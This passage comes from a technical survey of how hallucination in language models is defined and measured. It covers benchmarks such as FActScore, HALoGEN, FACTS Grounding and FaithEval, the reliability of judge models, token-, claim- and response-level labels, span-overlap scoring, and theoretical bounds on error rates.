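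Errors can also build up over a biography, unlike in a short answer. Claims near the end were less accurate than those near the beginning. Accuracy was also lower for more obscure people, falling for ChatGPT from 80 per cent on the best known to 16 per cent on the least known.

Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims. In 13 cases, a sentence in Wikipedia contradicted the claim. For example, PerplexityAI gave 2023 as the year the fighter Glover Teixeira became a US citizen, but Wikipedia gave 2020. In seven cases, the verdict relied on the whole page, often because it lacked something the annotators expected it to mention. One of these claims was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charity. Rejecting it relies on the closed-world assumption again, and the omission is weak evidence that the claim is false, because an encyclopedia page can easily leave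 out an actor's donations. Three more cases were annotation mistakes, and in another Wikipedia was wrong.

An automatic version of FActScore came within 2 per cent of the human scores. That is close enough for comparing models, but it is weaker evidence that any one claim was judged correctly, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out in an average.

Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, extended the approach to nine tasks, with 10,923 prompts and 14 models from 2024 or earlier. The unit and the reference change with the task:

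| Task | What the software checks | What it compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Writing Python code | Each imported software package | The Python package index |
| Finding academic references | The title of each reference | Semantic Scholar, a search engine for papers |
| Summarising a text | Each claim that GPT-3.5 extracts | The text, with GPT-3.5 deciding on entailment |
| Describing a meeting between two historical figures | Whether the response accepts that they met | Their lifespans, which never overlap |

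The hallucination score is the share of unsupported units, averaged over the responses where the model did not refuse. GPT-4's score ranged from 4 to 86 per cent depending on the task. For summaries, Ravichander and colleagues, like Maynez and colleagues, count a statement that is not in the source text as a hallucination even if it is true.

They also checked 100 of the software's verdicts by hand for each of three tasks, and agreed with 91 per cent on summaries, 92 per cent on simplified texts and 83 per cent on historical meetings. These figures are encouraging but, unlike kappa, are not corrected for chance agreement.

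### Errors that single words do not show

A response can imply something it never states. One HALoGEN prompt asks about the famous meeting between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, which could not have happened because Watt died 25 years before Nietzsche was born. A response could describe both men's ideas accurately and still mislead the reader, because describing the meeting implies that it happened. A judge of the whole response can fail it for this implication, whereas an annotator looking for wrong words might have to mark almost everything.

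Misattribution is another example. PerplexityAI's biography of the actor Chadwick Boseman included, without attribution, a prediction that his achievements would prove as heroic as his characters'. Wikipedia has nearly the same words, but as a quoted opinion from a journalist at *The Guardian*. Comparing the wording would miss this error, so a judge would find it only by checking who made the claim.

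Claim checking does not catch every misattribution. Ravichander and colleagues check whether a cited paper exists, but they leave to future work the case where a model credits a real paper with a claim the paper does not make. To catch this error, a judge would have to treat "this paper found that chloroquine cures COVID-19" as a claim about the paper and then read the paper.

A model's sentences can also contradict each other. Suppose the travel assistant calls XY117 the first flight of the day and later says that an earlier flight is full. If the tool result covers only XY117, it can't confirm or refute either statement, but they can't both be true. *HALO* (2023), a classification of hallucinations, calls this logical inconsistency. Software that checks each claim separately against the tool result would miss the contradiction. To catch it, the judge has to include the model's earlier sentences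 in the context.

### FACTS Grounding and the Vectara leaderboard

FACTS Grounding tests long answers based on a document of up to 32,000 tokens. The documents come from fields such as law, medicine and finance, and every prompt includes an instruction to use only the document. When Google DeepMind (2024) launched it with 1,719 examples, the best model scored 83.6 per cent.

The second version, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), uses the same prompts but has Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 as its new judges. Each judge decides whether the prompt supports every claim that needs support, and one unsupported claim fails the response. The judges also reject responses that avoid the question, because a model could otherwise score well by writing almost nothing. For example, if a user asks why a company's revenue fell, they reject a response that says only that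 the company faced challenges.

The table shows ten of the 15 models tested in December 2025. The last column comes from a separate test in which the models answered factual questions from memory. Most margins of error are about two points.

| Model | FACTS Grounding v2 (%) | Questions from memory (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 |
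| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 30.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 61.8 | 29.0 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 | 43.2 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 |
| o4-mini | 29.3 | 20.5 |

Models that recalled more facts were not consistently more faithful to a document. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions answered from memory but five points lower on grounding. Gemini 2.5 Flash came second on grounding, though it answered fewer than a third of the memory questions correctly.

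The scores look low partly because a long answer has many claims that could fail. If each claim independently has probability *p* of being supported, a response with *n* claims passes with probability *p*ⁿ. With *p* = 0.99, a response with ten claims passes about 90 per cent of the time, and one with 40 claims only about 67 per cent. Real errors are not independent, but the calculation shows why it is hard to convert a pass rate into an error rate for claims.

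Vectara's leaderboard measures hallucination in models' summaries of articles. The current version, from November 2025, uses more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, while the original version used 1,000 articles. Models must use only the article, draw no inferences and keep the summary to at most a fifth of the article's length. HHEM scores each summary. Refusals do not count towards the hallucination rate, so the leaderboard also reports how often each model answers.

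Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate on Vectara's test at launch, 3.3 per cent, while GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10 per cent. Rates were generally higher for longer and more complex articles. Gemini 3 Pro, at 13.6 per cent, missed the top 25, although only one of the 15 models on FACTS Grounding was clearly ahead of it. The two tests reward different things. Vectara's prompt forbids inference, so a model that stays close to the wording of the passage should do well, while FACTS Grounding also requires a full answer to the user's question.

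Vectara sells both HHEM and a product that corrects hallucinations, so it controls the detector and has a financial interest in the results. Neither set of results covers models released in 2026.

### How often the judges are wrong

Cheng and colleagues compared possible judges with human labels on 320 responses. Their published percentages imply that people considered 252 of the responses grounded and 68 ungrounded, and that the judges did as follows:

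| Judge | Grounded responses passed, of 252 | Ungrounded responses caught, of 68 | All responses passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 252 | 68 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, new prompt | 210 | 33 | 77 |
| GPT-5, new prompt | 183 | 46 | 64 |
| GPT-5, old prompt | 234 | 19 | 88 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash missed just over half of the ungrounded responses. GPT-5 caught two-thirds of them, but it also failed 69 responses that the annotators had accepted. A judge that passed everything would have agreed with the annotators 79 per cent of the time, more often than either of the chosen judges, but it would never find a hallucination. Cheng and colleagues sensibly chose judges by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for grounded and ungrounded responses. The chosen pair scored about 65 per cent.

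The pass rate depends heavily on the judge's instructions. In the last two rows, the same model judged the same responses and passed 88 per cent of them with the old prompt but 64 per cent with the new one. The fall in the top score from 83.6 to 74.2 per cent between the two versions of FACTS Grounding is therefore not evidence that models have become less faithful.

Judge models may also rate their own outputs too generously. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier evidence of this and use judges from two companies, Google and OpenAI, to reduce the effect. Models from these companies got the four highest grounding scores, but OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini came last, so favouritism towards a company's models cannot explain most of the ranking. The paper does not measure this bias directly.

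Judging is much easier when the reference is complete and narrow. *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) tested 29 models on facts about its author's life, and strong judge models identified known hallucinations with an F1 of 0.93. The test is small, but it suggests that much of the difficulty in FACTS Grounding comes from long documents and long answers.

### When the context is false

The procedure treats the context as true. In *FaithEval*, Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2024) test what happens when the context is false. They took multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren and had a language model write several paragraphs of invented evidence for a wrong answer. Their examples of false claims include wood being magnetic and water freezing at 100 degrees Celsius. About 1,000 questions passed their checks. The tested model must answer using only the context, and its response counts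 as correct if it mentions the planted answer.

Suppose a passage says that water freezes at 100 °C, and a user asks for the freezing point. The definitions give different verdicts on the two obvious answers:

| Definition | "100 °C" | "0 °C" |
|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | Faithful | Factual hallucination |
| Huang and colleagues | Factuality hallucination | Faithfulness hallucination |
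| Bang and colleagues | Not a hallucination | Intrinsic hallucination |
| Liu and colleagues, if the passage wins | Not a hallucination | Hallucination |
| Liu and colleagues, if general knowledge wins | Hallucination | Not a hallucination |
| Jurafsky and Martin | Hallucination | Not a hallucination |

Huang and colleagues' scheme classes both answers as hallucinations. In this case, reducing one type of hallucination increases the other. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch For LLMs?* that methods for making models more factual can make them less faithful to the context.

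A third answer, "The passage gives 100 °C, but water actually freezes at 0 °C," avoids the dilemma by reporting what the passage says without misleading the user about water. A strict claim-by-claim judge would fail it because the passage contradicts the second half. FaithEval would count it as correct because it mentions the planted answer, so a high score does not show that a model endorsed the falsehood. The instruction to use only the context makes "100 °C" a fair target for a test, but in a medical assistant, an answer like the third would be much safer.

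In one of FaithEval's two other parts, Ming and colleagues removed the evidence for the answer from the passage and told models to reply "unknown". Accuracy fell by 13.6 to 68.4 percentage points from its level on the original passages across 18 models from 2024 or earlier. Phi-3-medium's accuracy fell the most, from 75.8 per cent to 7.4 per cent.

In the other part, two documents disagree, for instance about the tiger's name in *Life of Pi*, and the right reply is "conflict". The three verdicts do not work well here, because one document entails a claim that the other contradicts. The definition of entailment requires taking the whole context to be true, which is impossible when the documents disagree. A judge needs a policy for handling conflicts or a fourth verdict for conflicting evidence.

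### Different claims, different scores

The way a judge splits a response can change the score even if every verdict is correct. Neither of the travel assistant's two sentences is fully supported, so a judge who scores whole sentences gives the response 0 per cent. Splitting it into the five claims in the table gives 20 per cent. If the judge also separates "XY117 leaves from Heathrow" from "XY117 leaves from Terminal 5" and adds "XY117 is a flight", three of seven claims are supported and the score is 43 per cent. The assistant could raise its score further by adding trivial truths about Heathrow.

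A rule that fails a response for one bad claim avoids this problem, because the wrong departure time remains wrong however the judge splits the answer. But a careless split can create an error. If the judge shortens "XY117 leaves at 08:25 unless the fog persists" to "XY117 leaves at 08:25", it checks a claim the response did not make.

Claims can also depend on each other. The claim about the reservation presupposes that a seat remained, so a judge could count one misunderstanding twice. Min and colleagues' annotators could mark a claim as irrelevant if it depended on an earlier unsupported claim, but the irrelevant claim still lowered the score.

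### Where the fault lies

Judging a response as a whole does little to help a developer find the error. For example, HHEM might score a 200-word summary 0.3 without identifying which sentence is wrong. Judging each claim separately narrows the search but doesn't reveal the cause of the error.

Ravichander and colleagues searched training data for the causes of some of the hallucinations they had found. The names of nonexistent software packages that models imported often appeared in the data. Models also gave the wrong universities for US senators, even though the correct information was often in the data. Both errors count as unsupported, but cleaner data might prevent the first and would do little about the second.

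## How token labels and response labels relate

Benchmarks often collect labels at one level and report results at another. In RAGTruth, for example, annotators marked hallucinated spans, but Niu and colleagues also counted the responses that contained at least one. Converting span labels to response labels discards information and can change which model or detector scores best.

### From tokens to responses and back

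Under the usual rule, one bad token makes a bad response. If a response has *n* tokens with labels *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, its own label is

*Y* = max(*y*₁, *y*₂, …, *y*ₙ).

The travel assistant's answer, with eight hallucinated tokens out of 30, gets a response label of 1, and it would get the same label with only one hallucinated token. Token labels can be recovered from a response label only when it is 0, which means that every token is labeled 0. A response label of 1 means only that at least one token is hallucinated. For a 30-token response, that leaves 2³⁰ − 1 possible patterns of token labels, or more than a billion.

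Researchers sometimes test a response-level detector on spans by giving every span the score of the whole response. *SpanUQ* (2026) points out that right and wrong spans in the same response then have identical scores, so even a perfect response-level detector cannot rank them.

The rule also penalises length, as it does on FACTS Grounding. If each claim independently has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, a response with 20 claims has an 18 per cent chance of containing at least one error, and a response with 100 claims has a 63 per cent chance. A model that writes long reports can fail more than three times as often as one that writes short answers, even though its claims are just as accurate.

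False alarms build up in the same way. TokenHD-8B wrongly flagged about 1.3 per cent of the tokens in correct solutions. If those flags fell independently, only about one in 700 correct solutions of 500 tokens would have no flagged tokens. Software that turns token flags into a response label therefore needs a strict threshold or a minimum number of flagged tokens.

### Why errors are not independent

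One mistake can cause others. An assistant that misreads the number of free seats may then offer the user one of them. Some prompts are also harder than others. ChatGPT, for example, made more errors when writing biographies of obscure people. Suppose that half of a model's prompts never produce an error and that claims in the other half are wrong 2 per cent of the time. The average error rate is still 1 per cent, but only 43 per cent of responses with 100 claims would contain an error, rather than the 63 per cent expected if errors were equally likely on every prompt.

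Without independence, the error rate for claims only sets limits on the error rate for responses. If every response has *n* claims, a bad one has at least one wrong claim and at most *n*. Write *p* for the share of claims that are wrong and *R* for the share of responses with an error. Then

*p* ≤ *R* ≤ min(1, *np*).

For 20 claims and *p* = 0.01, *R* can range from 1 to 20 per cent. Assuming independence gives 18 per cent, which is close to the top of this range, so it will usually be too high if errors cluster.

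### Two systems, three error rates

Suppose two travel assistants each write 100 answers, and every answer has ten claims and 200 tokens. System A gets the minutes of a departure time wrong in 30 answers, so each of those answers has one wrong token and one wrong claim. System B makes no mistakes in 90 answers but invents half of each of the other ten, or five claims and 100 tokens per answer.

| | System A | System B |
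|---|---|---|
| Wrong tokens | 30 of 20,000 (0.15%) | 1,000 of 20,000 (5%) |
| Wrong claims | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |
| Answers with an error | 30 of 100 (30%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |

System A has the lower hallucination rate by tokens and by claims, and System B has the lower rate by answers. If System B invented only two claims each time it hallucinated, its rate by claims would fall to 2 per cent, and System A would be better only by tokens. None of the three rates measures harm. A wrong departure time can make someone miss a flight, while five invented claims about the terminal's architecture might not matter.

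Response-level and token-level hallucination rates can diverge similarly in real data. In RAGTruth, business descriptions contain a hallucination more than twice as often as answers to questions. Huang and Lane (2026) reuse the test responses from both tasks in *SHAM-Bench* and find almost the same share of hallucinated words, 4.0 per cent in the descriptions and 4.1 per cent in the answers.

### Scoring partial overlap

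A detector that looks for spans rarely marks exactly the same characters as the annotators. A common way to score the result is intersection over union (IoU). If *G* is the set of characters that the annotators marked and *D* is the set that the detector marked, then

IoU = |*D* ∩ *G*| / |*D* ∪ *G*|.

Suppose annotators mark "08:55" and a detector marks "leaves at 08:55". The two spans share five of the 15 characters marked in total, so the IoU is 0.33. If a match requires an IoU of at least 0.75, this counts as a miss, although the detector found the error.

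For any pair of markings, F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), which gives 0.5 here. Huang and Lane therefore expect the two measures to rank detectors similarly. But the rankings can differ when scores are averaged over responses. A detector with IoUs of 1 and 0 on two responses has a mean of 0.5 on both measures. A detector with an IoU of 0.4 on both responses has a lower mean IoU (0.4) but a higher mean F1 (0.57).

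Long spans dominate any score that counts tokens or characters. If a detector finds "which opened in 2008" but misses the wrong "55", it has found four of five hallucinated tokens but only one of two errors. CH-Wang and colleagues therefore score each span separately. Their recall is the share of each annotated span that the detector covers, averaged over all annotated spans. Their precision is the share of each predicted span that the annotators marked, averaged over all predicted spans. Scoring the example this way lowers recall from 80 to 50 per cent.

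Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, propose a measure called Span Coverage F1, which gives full credit to any prediction that lies wholly inside an annotated span and none to a prediction that extends beyond it. The measures treat the two possible boundary errors differently:

| Measure | Annotators mark "08:55", detector marks "leaves at 08:55" | Annotators mark "leaves at 08:55", detector marks "08:55" |
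|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| IoU | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Character F1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0 | 1 |

Span Coverage F1 suits annotations that mark extra text around each error. Used alone, it is easy to exploit, because a detector gets full credit for marking a single character in each span. Belikova and Rykov test this case and present the measure as a complement to the others.

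### How well annotators agree on boundaries

Much of the evidence on boundaries comes from Mu-SHROOM, a 2025 competition in which teams located hallucinated spans in model answers in 14 languages. Several people annotated each answer. For the IoU score, a character counted as hallucinated if more than half of the annotators had marked it. A second score measured how closely a system's confidence followed the share of annotators who had marked each character.

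The English test set has 154 answers and 1,665 sets of annotations, or about 11 per answer. Belikova and Rykov compared each annotator with the majority of the others. The average IoU was 0.56, while F1 for exactly matching spans was only 0.29. They also found that in 22.3 per cent of 6,280 pairs of differing annotations, one annotator had marked the same number of spans as the other but drawn them more tightly. Most disagreements therefore involved more than how tightly to draw the boundaries.

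The University of California, Santa Cruz team, which had the best average ranking in the competition, annotated the English validation set itself. Huang, He and colleagues (2025), in *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, report that the team members' average IoU with the official labels was 0.43. The best member reached 0.48, and the team's best system reached 0.57. They describe this as "better-than-human accuracy", but also suggest that the annotators lacked the exact reference texts and may have followed different guidelines. The official annotators are a fairer comparison, and their 0.56 on the test set is much closer to the 0.61 of the team's best single system there. A system can also match the majority better than individual annotators do without being better at finding errors, because the majority label averages out each annotator's habits.

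Because of this disagreement, the team also used a more lenient score, MaxIoU, which compares a prediction only with the annotation most similar to it. If one annotator marks "have", another marks "have reserved" and a third marks the whole clause about the reservation, a detector that marks any one of these spans gets a perfect score. But a poor prediction can also get a perfect score if it matches one careless annotator's span.

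The same team's experiments show how much can go wrong between a claim and its words. They tried three ways of locating errors in the English test answers with the help of retrieved documents:

| Method | IoU |
|---|---|
| A model copies out the unsupported text | 0.56 |
| A model corrects the answer with as few changes as possible, and software marks the differences | 0.53 |
| Software checks separate facts, and a model maps the false ones back to words | 0.22 |

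On inspection, the third method was reasonably good at identifying false facts but very unreliable at mapping them back to words. It might have seemed adequate if it had been judged by claims rather than by words.

Huang and Lane found similar problems on a larger scale. SHAM-Bench combines 6,461 responses from six datasets in which people had marked spans, including RAGTruth and Mu-SHROOM. When GPT-5-mini was prompted to find unsupported text, the text it marked overlapped at least partly with 7,542 of the 10,066 annotated spans, or 74.9 per cent. Huang and Lane take this to mean that many apparent errors are only disagreements about where a span starts and ends.

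This measure is generous because one shared word counts as a match, so a detector that marked everything would score 100 per cent. When GPT-5-mini marked too much, its spans were on average 23 words too long, and when it marked too little, they were 31 words too short. These differences are large, since the average response has only 10.5 hallucinated words.

GPT-5.4 then classified the 2,524 spans that GPT-5-mini had missed completely. It attributed 64 per cent to errors in the human labels, such as marking an acceptable paraphrase or a stray fragment. Another 14 per cent were overgeneralisations, 11 per cent were unsupported details, 7 per cent were misattributions and 3 per cent were subjective language. If the classification is right, about 16 per cent of all the annotated spans are faulty, and possibly more, since nobody checked the spans that GPT-5-mini had found. But no expert verified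 the classification, and both models are from OpenAI, which could have biased it. The 64 per cent figure is therefore a good reason to re-examine the labels, though it doesn't reliably estimate how many are wrong.

The Mu-SHROOM organisers' 2026 competition, on descriptions of images, was no easier. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a best average IoU of 0.51 across four languages. This score is not directly comparable with the Mu-SHROOM results, because the 2026 competition counted a character as hallucinated if any annotator had marked it. The rankings were also unstable. When the organisers repeatedly resampled the test set, the leading English system ranked anywhere from first to tenth on a score that also accounted for error type.

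### Larger units and different winners

Judging whole sentences avoids most disagreements about where a hallucinated span begins and ends. Huang and Lane mark a sentence as hallucinated if any annotated span overlaps it, and they apply the same rule to the spans that detectors predict. The table gives the average F1 over six tasks and the F1 for translation alone, both as percentages.

| Detector | Tokens, all tasks | Sentences, all tasks | Tokens, translation | Sentences, translation |
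|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, trained on RAGTruth | 51.8 | 63.8 | 39.8 | 50.7 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 49.8 | 69.1 | 43.5 | 75.9 |
| LettuceDetect | 48.2 | 63.8 | 38.2 | 62.5 |
| PsiloQA | 23.9 | 48.4 | 21.6 | 67.1 |

GPT-5-mini scores below the Llama detector on tokens but above it on sentences. The reversal is larger for translation, where PsiloQA, a small detector trained on machine-made labels, has about half the Llama detector's score on tokens but beats it by 16 points on sentences. PsiloQA marks too much text, probably because 96 per cent of its training examples contained hallucinations. When a detector marks a whole sentence because of one wrong word, token-level scoring counts the other words as errors, while sentence-level scoring counts the sentence as correctly marked.

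A detector that flags nearly everything can therefore get a high sentence score. On the summaries that Zhou and colleagues used, PsiloQA had the highest sentence score, 90.6 per cent. But 91 per cent of these mostly one-sentence summaries contain a hallucination, so flagging every sentence would score about the same.

The opposite problem arises when most responses are clean. SHAM-Bench scores each response separately and gives a detector full marks for flagging nothing in a clean one. This is probably much of the reason the Llama detector scores between 65.4 and 86.5 per cent on SHAM-Bench's three RAGTruth tasks, compared with a span F1 of 52.7 per cent in Niu and colleagues' test. Vázquez and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their scores. Between 15.5 and 25.5 per cent of their test responses had no marked span, depending on the language, but the systems left between 30.7 and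 46.0 per cent unmarked.

Hossain, Ray Choudhury and Alhoori (2025) use "token-level" differently in *SciHallu*. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite paragraphs from research papers published between 2018 and 2021, with instructions either to introduce errors in words, sentences or the whole paragraph, or to preserve the meaning. Each of the 62,596 resulting paragraphs has a single label for the kind of edit, so "token-level" describes the size of the intended error, not its location.

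They tested whether six fairly small models could detect the errors and name their level. Phi-4, with 14 billion weights, recognised 81.8 per cent of the paragraphs with token-level errors as hallucinated, but identified the level correctly in only 0.3 per cent. None of the other models exceeded 2.4 per cent. The models may have misinterpreted the categories, which are also blurred because GPT-4o-mini could make any number of edits. A paragraph with five wrong words could reasonably be classed as having a sentence-level error. The annotators agreed very closely (kappa of about 0.9), but they checked whether an edit matched its stated label and explanation, which is easier than finding an unknown error.

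### Omissions

Suppose a user asks whether it is still possible to get on XY117, and the assistant replies, "XY117 leaves at 08:25 from Heathrow Terminal 5." The tool result supports every token and every claim, so the response gets a 0. But the assistant does not mention that the flight is full, so the user may set off for the airport.

Information missing from an answer has no tokens to label. Zhou and colleagues' labels for translations have the same limit. *ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) has a separate class for answers that omit something the user needed, the only one of its hallucination classes without spans.

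Many definitions would not count the reply as a hallucination, because it contains neither the unsupported content that Maynez and colleagues require nor the false content that Liu and colleagues require. A judge can recognise the omission only by considering the question, since the same reply would be complete if the user had asked when and where the flight leaves. To locate the error, an annotator could highlight the "0" in the tool result as something the reply should have included.

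### True words that mislead together

Suppose the tool returns two flights, XY117 with no seats and XY119 with six. The assistant writes, "XY117 leaves at 08:25. Six seats are left." Each sentence is true of one of the flights, but together they imply that XY117 has six seats. A judge who rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own would probably catch the error, because the second claim becomes "Six seats are left on XY117".

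It is harder to label at the token level. An annotator could mark "Six", but the simplest repair might be to add "on XY119" and leave the existing words unchanged. Under a rule that marks only words to delete or replace, an annotator who chooses this repair will mark nothing. The response label computed from the tokens will then be 0, although someone judging the whole response would label it 1.

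### Harmless additions

The levels can also differ in the other direction. If the assistant departs from the tool result only by saying that Terminal 5 opened in 2008, the whole response fails under a strict rule, even though the remark is true and few travellers would object to it.

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) allows for this with graded labels. Annotators marked spans in 660 summaries written by ten models. The summaries were chosen because automatic detectors tended to disagree about them. A "benign" span is clearly a hallucination, but a reader would accept it because general knowledge, common sense or logic supports it. A "questionable" span is one that people might reasonably classify either way, and an "unwanted" span is clearly a hallucination and not benign. Each summary takes the worst label among its spans, with labels ranked from best to worst as consistent, benign,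 questionable and unwanted.

Agreement between annotators depended on how the grades were grouped. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does, was 0.748 for the consistent and unwanted classes. It was 0.679 when benign summaries counted as consistent, and 0.58 when questionable summaries formed a third class. These figures overstate how well people agree when they work alone, because they were measured after the annotators had discussed their differences. Before the discussion, agreement was sometimes as low as zero.

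The choice of grades also changes the ranking of models. The table gives the share of summaries that count as hallucinated for four of the ten models.

| Model | Unwanted only (%) | Unwanted or questionable (%) | Any hallucination (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3 | 52.5 | 65.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.3 | 54.1 | 62.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.2 | 62.3 | 83.6 |
| Phi-3-mini | 63.9 | 73.8 | 78.7 |

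Claude 3.5 Sonnet does much better than Phi-3-mini if only unwanted hallucinations count, but worse if benign ones count too. A company that wants summaries to add useful background would prefer Claude, but one that needs every statement to come from the document, as in a legal summary, might not. Bao and colleagues selected difficult cases, so the rates are high and don't measure how often these models hallucinate in general.

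### Choosing a measure

| Purpose | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Highlighting doubtful words for a reader | Span scores with partial credit |
| Correcting a text automatically | Smallest-span labels, and a check of the corrected text |
| Deciding whether to release an answer | A response label that takes account of severity and omissions |
| Comparing models that write answers of different lengths | The share of wrong claims, with the number of claims |
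| Estimating how many users receive a wrong answer | The share of responses with an error |

When a detector highlights errors for a reader, marking "leaves at 08:55" instead of "08:55" does little harm, so requiring an exact match is too strict. A correction program needs tighter boundaries because it might otherwise rewrite text that was right. Even then, checking the corrected text is a better test than measuring span overlap, since two different repairs can both be correct.

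A developer deciding whether to release an answer needs a response label from a judge who has seen the user's question. If the label were computed from spans, the reply about the full flight would be released and the one about 2008 could be blocked. When one model writes much more than another, the share of wrong claims is a fairer comparison than the share of bad responses. The comparison also needs the number of claims, because trivial truths can lower the share of wrong ones.

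## Uncertainty, guessing and abstention

Most of the labels so far depend on what a model wrote, not on its confidence. Suppose the travel assistant had written, "I think XY117 leaves at 08:55, but please check with the airline." The time is still wrong, but the traveller now has a warning. Whether the sentence is a hallucination depends on whether the definition takes confidence into account.

"Confidence" can refer to the wording of an answer, such as "I think" or "definitely", or to the probabilities that the model gives its tokens, which users do not normally see. A model can write "definitely" even when it gave several answers almost equal probability.

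### Hedged mistakes

*Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which teams built detectors for hallucinations in Arabic answers. Two of the competition's four tasks combine datasets whose annotators followed different rules.

The first dataset, HalluScore, has 14,059 answers from 17 models. Its annotators counted a fabricated or unsupported claim as a hallucination if the model presented it as fact. If a wrong answer expressed hesitation or a lack of knowledge, they counted it as an error but not a hallucination. The second dataset, HalluTruthQA, has 4,000 answers. Under its guidelines, any false, unsupported or misleading claim makes the whole answer a hallucination, even if the main conclusion is right, with no exception for hedging.

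The travel assistant's hedged sentence would therefore be an error under the first rule and a hallucination under the second. Annotators agreed closely under both rules (kappa of at least 0.94 for HalluScore and 0.92 for HalluTruthQA), so agreement gives no reason to prefer either. But if a detector is trained on both datasets, its training data could contain similar hedged mistakes with opposite labels.

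The argument for the first rule is that a warning changes what people do. A traveller who reads "please check" is less likely to miss the flight. The drawback is that two answers with the same false time get different labels, and a model can score better by hedging everything. Recording separately whether a claim is false and whether the answer expressed doubt about it would be more informative. Researchers could then apply either rule to the same labels.

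### Writing true statements and recognising them

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, and OpenAI's post of the same name about the paper defines them as "plausible but false statements". Kalai and colleagues judge each response as a whole against the facts, counting it as an error if it contains even one falsehood. Their definition does not include the model's confidence, but confidence is central to their explanation of why models hallucinate.

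"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives an example in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

The first half of the explanation concerns pretraining. Kalai and colleagues show that a model that cannot recognise valid statements will also generate invalid ones:

1. Divide all plausible statements into valid ones, *V*, and errors, *E*.
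2. Build a test in which half the examples are valid statements drawn from the same distribution as the training data, and half are errors picked uniformly at random.
3. Use the language model as a classifier. It accepts a statement as valid if the model gives that statement a probability above 1/|*E*|.
4. Compare the classifier's error rate, *m*, with *g*, the probability that the model generates an error.

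The result is

*g* ≥ 2*m* − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures calibration at one threshold. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and the total the training distribution gives them. The full theorem also covers prompts, replacing |*V*|/|*E*| with the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong ones.

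The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. The first is accepting an error. Every accepted error has a probability above 1/|*E*|, so the model generates accepted errors at least as often as they appear among the random errors in the test. The second is rejecting a valid statement. The model gives rejected statements the same total probability as the training distribution does, to within δ. Valid statements can account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of that total, because each rejected statement has a probability of 1/|*E*| or less, so the rest must go to rejected errors.

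Suppose that people asked for a certain woman's birthday always give the right date, but the model's training data did not include it. The model gives each of 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 errors and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". Each date has a probability of 1/365, which is below the threshold of 1/364, and "I don't know" has a probability of zero, so the classifier rejects every response. It gets the valid half of the test wrong and the other half right, so *m* is 0.5. Here δ is zero, and *g* must be at least 1 − 2/364, or about 0.995. The actual error rate is 364/365, or about 0.997.

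A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors. This does not contradict the theorem, because the model would put all its probability on a response that people never give to this question, so δ would be 1. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the claim that all language models must hallucinate. A program that answered from a database or a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli's proof that hallucination is inevitable does not rule out such a program, because the program is not a general problem solver.

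Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the accepted statements had too much or too little total probability, scaling their probabilities down or up would improve the model's predictions, and pretraining normally makes such improvements. Later training can make δ larger. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. The theorem is therefore mainly informative about models that have had only pretraining.

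The bound also assumes that the training data contain no errors and that prompts come from the same distribution in training and in use. Neither assumption is realistic, but Kalai and colleagues expect violations to raise the error rate, so the bound should still hold.

### Facts that appear only once

Some facts, such as birthdays and departure times, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work them out from other facts. Nothing about the number XY117 implies a departure at 08:25. For these facts, Kalai and colleagues relate the error rate to the singleton rate, *s*, the share of training examples whose question is answered exactly once in the data. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear only once, they expect a pretrained model to be wrong about at least 20 per cent of birthdays.

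The idea comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, about a fifth of future sightings should be of new species. Similarly, if many facts appear only once, many others probably do not appear at all.

The precise bound holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent:

*g* ≥ *s* − 2/*e* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

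where *N* is the number of training examples and *e* is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The correction for *N* is large unless there is a lot of data. With a singleton rate of 20 per cent, perfect calibration and a million birthday examples, the guaranteed error rate is only about 8 per cent. With 100 million examples, it is about 18 per cent.

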